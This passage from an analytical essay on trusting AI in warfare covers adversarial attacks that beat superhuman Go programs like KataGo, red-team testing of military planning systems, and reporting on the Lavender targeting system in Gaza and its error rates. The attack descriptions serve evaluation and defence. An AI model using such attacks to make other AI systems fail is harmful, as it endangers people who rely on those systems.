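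In the crossing example, suppose the staff choose correctly in 66 percent of ordinary cases and 40 percent of cases with the trap. The system is then the better adviser unless the enemy sets the trap in more than a third of crossings. If the trap fooled the staff as often as the system, the system would never be worse than the staff. To justify ignoring a system that an enemy can deceive, one therefore also needs to know how the staff would do in the same situation and how often the enemy can create it.

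This arithmetic leaves out one advantage people have, which is that an enemy can practise thousands of times against a stolen copy of the software but not against a brigade commander. Keeping the software secret helps, though perhaps not enough. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs that it had never trained against. People who learned the ring method have beaten several other programs. An enemy might find a weakness in a commercial model and try to exploit it in a military system built in a similar way.

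### Testing against an opponent who adapts

An army could give one team a copy of the planning system, a simulator and several months to train an opponent that makes the system fail. The test report would then state both the system's ordinary success rate and how much effort the first reliable attack took. Tseng and colleagues measure this effort by comparing the computing used for the attack with the computing used to train the defender. One attacker is not enough, because attackers tend to repeat what already works. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method for training opponents with meaningfully different strategies, which found failures in programs that had already finished training. One of the paper's test games is about cooking, so a military version is still some way off.

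Such tests depend heavily on the simulator. If simulated tanks cross mud too easily, the trained opponent will learn to exploit this, and the army will correct a weakness that no real enemy could use. A failed search for attacks is also weak evidence that none exist. After eight rounds, the defended KataGo could beat every attacker it had met, but it still lost to the ninth attacker.

A system could also warn its users when its inputs look unfamiliar, but the warning would have to come from something other than its usual confidence score. In 250 games against the attacker that exploited passing, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent after its last move, but won only 1.2 percent of them. The attacker's network estimated the attacker's chance at 98.6 percent, which was almost exactly right. A second network trained on different games can therefore reveal an error that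 the first one misses, although this one had been trained using the same exploit. A more general alarm could report that the situation resembles nothing in the tests, for instance because no exercise included an enemy who abandoned a position overnight. The threshold for this alarm would be hard to set, because every river differs from the last and a staff will soon ignore an alarm that goes off at every crossing.

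More computing helps somewhat. KataGo lost less often when it looked further ahead, and 500,000 search steps were enough to find the right move in eight of ten losing positions the researchers examined. But in five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion steps.

Limits on use can remove a known weakness completely, as the rule against early passing did, but each rule covers only the trick that prompted it. The army might similarly forbid the crossing system from treating a bank as undefended based on a single drone flight. Such rules also have drawbacks. The passing rule makes KataGo keep playing after the game is plainly decided, and the drone rule would sometimes delay a brigade by an hour it can't spare.

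The army therefore has to keep testing. Richard and colleagues' proposal to put an expiry date on test evidence suits this problem, provided the evidence also lapses early when the enemy visibly changes its methods. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Correcting a particular weakness after someone has found it takes comparatively little computing, so units should report suspicious failures quickly and the army should pass the reports on to every other user.

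### How war differs from Go

Tseng and colleagues argue that if nobody can make a program robust in Go, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks. In Go the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. An enemy in war can hide forces, jam radios, plant false reports and tamper with data. The Go programs were also far better than people at their task, and nobody has shown that a planning system is.

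In other respects, attacking is easier in Go than in war. The attacker could play as many practice games as it needed against an exact copy of KataGo and see the result of each one. An enemy without a copy would have to experiment on the battlefield, losing lives in each attempt, and could rarely tell from the outcome why the other side chose a particular crossing. KataGo also played the whole game without anyone to point out the ring. A staff that checks the far bank before the boats leave is much harder to exploit than software whose recommendations all become orders.

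The attacker's poor results against novices suggest that it could beat KataGo with terrible Go only because KataGo was certain to make every move, whereas a commander can reject a system's recommendation. An enemy who empties the bend and hides guns nearby has fewer guns to defend the road site if the brigade crosses there instead. The trap is worth setting only if the enemy can be fairly sure that the commander will follow the system, so a commander known to follow it every time makes the enemy's task easier.

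## Lavender in Gaza: relying on a reported accuracy figure

When officers approve whatever a system recommends, nobody catches its mistakes. Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israeli intelligence officers had worked this way in Gaza with Lavender, a system that rated people as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of Lavender's results, found them about 90 percent accurate, and stopped requiring anyone to ask why the system had marked a particular person. The Israeli military denies this.

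### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, the only people Israel bombed in their homes were senior commanders, and only after lengthy cross-checking of the evidence on each. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever their rank, which meant tens of thousands of people. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members.

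Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, explain the method in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The software starts from a few confirmed militants and scores everyone else by how statistically similar they are to those militants. The army then chooses a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

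About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found the selections 90 percent accurate. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people. B. described spending 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to hear whether the voice was a man's, because the military wings have no women. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and aircraft then bombed the house.

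### The denial and the later evidence

The Israeli military describes Lavender very differently, in an account it last updated in October 2026. The IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. It says an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. It also says that a person's presence in the database can never be the only basis for an attack, and that such tools reduce errors. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using AI that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one.

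Much of this concerns the rules, while the officers describe what people did, so both accounts could be partly true. The denial about prediction is harder to accept, because Abraham obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of a military AI centre. He described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He also insisted that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army had such a machine before the war, but not that officers later followed it without checking.

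The sample check, the 90 percent, the 37,000 and the 20 seconds all come from unnamed officers. Abraham interviewed six, four of whom gave the figure of 37,000, and the IDF denies that any such list exists. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems, though the evidence suggested that speed had mattered more than accuracy.

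Later work supports parts of the earlier account but does not confirm those numbers. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A Washington Post investigation, republished in the NZ Herald, also raised questions about accuracy, drawing on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Abraham and Szor's documentary *NAZA* (2026) presents testimony from 24 soldiers, all still anonymous. Some of that testimony had already appeared in Abraham's articles, so not all 24 are new witnesses. No test report on Lavender appears to be public.

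### A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 people

If the officers' figures are right and the sample was representative, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Sampling error changes this estimate only moderately. If staff checked 300 people and found that 270 were correctly marked, the true error rate very probably lies between 7 and 14 percent, which means roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people were wrongly marked.

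The reported 90 percent accuracy is the share of marked people who really were militants, not the share of Gaza's residents whom Lavender classified correctly. Accuracy of 90 percent in the second sense would be far worse. If 30,000 of the 2.3 million residents were militants, a system that judged 90 percent of each group correctly would mark 27,000 militants and 227,000 civilians. If the reported figure is right, Lavender wrongly marked only about one civilian in 600. That is impressive for software, but in a population that large it still comes to thousands of people.

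The error rate also depends on the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, and that the system then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a high threshold gives 20,000 names, 90 percent of them correct, and a lower one adds 17,000 names, 70 percent of them correct. The full list of 37,000 names would then contain 7,100 mistakes, an error rate of 19 percent. The officers do not mention checking a new sample after each change, so the army could have kept citing 90 percent when it was no longer true.

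None of these figures is a count of deaths, because nobody has published how many of the people on the list the army attacked.

### What the analysts agreed on

Abraham's article describes the sample result in one passage as 90 percent accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and in another as 10 percent of the people marked not belonging to Hamas's military wing. These are different measurements, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and officials. Under the law of armed conflict, membership of the military wing can make someone a lawful target, but a government job alone does not.

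If the analysts counted any affiliation as correct, and one in six of the affiliated people had only a civilian job, the reported accuracy would still be 90 percent, but only 75 percent of those marked would have been fighters and 9,250 of the 37,000 would not. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A model trained on those labels will tend to mark people who communicate as civil defence workers do, and an analyst using the same loose definition will count them as correct.

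The analysts could also have made the same factual mistakes as the software, because Israel had little independent knowledge of who the junior militants were. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. An analyst who reviewed only the phone's history would conclude that its user was a militant and agree with the system. It is not known whether the analysts had better evidence.

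### The people in the house

The 90 percent figure doesn't show who else is in the building. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the limit later dropped to five, then rose again. The IDF says it weighs expected civilian harm separately for every strike.

An officer whom Abraham calls A. gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians, most of them women and children. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses and kills everyone inside. If Lavender is 90 percent accurate, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, including ten men wrongly marked as militants. If Lavender were perfect, 100 strikes would kill 100 militants and 1,000 civilians. Even if the army cancelled the ten mistaken strikes without replacing them, the other 90 would kill 900 civilians. Waiting until the men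 left home could save far more people than correcting every error in the list.

The reported limits were maximums, so multiplying them by 37,000 would give a death toll that is far too high. Fifteen deaths for each person on the list would come to 555,000. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded just over 72,000 deaths from the whole war by February 2026, according to Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026).

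The army also had to know where the marked man was. If Lavender was right about 90 percent of the men and the tracking software was right about their location 80 percent of the time, only 72 of every 100 strikes would hit a militant. The 80 percent is hypothetical, but Abraham and Szor say that in many cases the target was not in the house. A strike could then kill his family even though Lavender had identified him correctly.

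Ben Daniel argues that "accuracy is not the same as restraint", because an army that trusts its targeting will attack more often. The Israeli army said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That total covers targets of every kind, so it does not show how much Lavender contributed. People decided to bomb junior militants at home, though an army could have used the same ratings to choose whom to watch more closely instead.

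### The practice beside London's safeguards

London's first requirement for relying on an opaque system is that it have a designated use. Lavender was reportedly an auxiliary tool until the army, based on one sample, let officers treat its output almost as an order. The sample tested whether the system recognised people linked to Hamas, but officers were using the output to decide whether to bomb a house with a family in it.

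London also wants developers to test a system on several data sets and deliberately look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. The officers describe one random sample from the first weeks of the war. A random sample of several hundred names might include too few teenagers or police officers to show whether the system was usually wrong about them. One source said that Lavender marked some minors.

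The officers also don't mention anything like London's prospective trial, which would have compared strikes based on Lavender with strikes based on ordinary intelligence work and counted the civilians killed in each. On continuing audits, B. said that staff checked the system's results at first but later confirmed only that the target was a man.

According to this account, the army met none of London's conditions, so Lavender is weak evidence against relying on black-box systems that have met them. It is stronger evidence that an organisation in a hurry may accept a single accuracy percentage as validation.

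### Reasons, and the time to check them

With the evidence for each name, officers could have caught some of the mistakes. That evidence might have included who was known to use the phone, when someone last matched the voice to the named man, and which source placed him in a military unit. Officers were already listening for a male voice. Where an older recording of the man existed, they could have compared the voices and perhaps discovered that his brother now had the phone. Such a simple comparison would often count as feasible under the duty to verify targets.

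But an officer with 20 seconds could read only a line or two of evidence. One source defended the short checks by saying that war leaves no time to investigate every target, and that junior militants did not justify the manpower. The first claim is doubtful, because the army needed to check only the people it was about to attack. If all 15,000 announced targets had been people on Lavender's list, that would have been about 430 a day, and 22 officers working ten-hour days could have spent half an hour on each. Half an hour may not be enough to establish that someone is a militant, and a phone can change hands soon after the check, but it is 90 times as long as 20 seconds. An intelligence service could probably have found the staff if its commanders had thought the checks worthwhile.

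B. described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets. Under that pressure, showing more evidence on the screen would probably have changed little unless commanders also accepted fewer strikes.

A mechanistic explanation would have been more useful to the people who tested Lavender than to the officers approving strikes. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name about building such a machine. The book listed changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently among the signs that could raise a person's rating. Nobody has confirmed that Lavender used these signs. If it did, testers who knew this could have foreseen that ratings would rise for ordinary families as soon as bombing drove them from their homes, and that a sample from the first weeks would soon stop being valid.

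### The comparison with human selection

B. defended Lavender by comparing it with people. Everyone in the unit had lost someone on 7 October, and B. had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier. This argument is serious because statistical rules often predict better than experts, and people also misidentify targets without software, as American soldiers in Afghanistan did when they mistook girls cutting grass for fighters.

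The reported sample cannot support the argument, however. It treated the analysts' judgement as correct, so every disagreement counted as Lavender's mistake. A fair test would start with a random set of people, including some with low ratings. Lavender and analysts given a normal amount of time would judge the same people separately. Researchers would then compare both sets of answers with evidence that neither had used, such as membership records captured later, and report the errors separately for groups such as police officers and militants' relatives.

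Even if Lavender clearly won that test, the result would not measure how many people each method puts at risk. Suppose human analysts are wrong 20 percent of the time but can approve only 1,000 targets. They would wrongly mark 200 people, while a system with half their error rate would wrongly mark 3,700 on a list of 37,000.

A defender can reply that the army would have bombed heavily anyway, with less information. Ben Daniel cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet discussion held about 48 hours into the war. According to that account, when the army's chief said the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. One of Abraham's sources considered even strikes on junior militants' homes more ethical than destroying evacuated high-rises as a deterrent. Ben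 Daniel, however, thinks Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. That is hard to establish, since air forces destroyed whole cities long before such software existed.

To decide between them, an investigator would need records of individual strikes showing whether each one began with a name from Lavender, what evidence the officer saw, how many civilian deaths the staff expected, and who died. The IDF presumably holds many of these records, but it has not published them.
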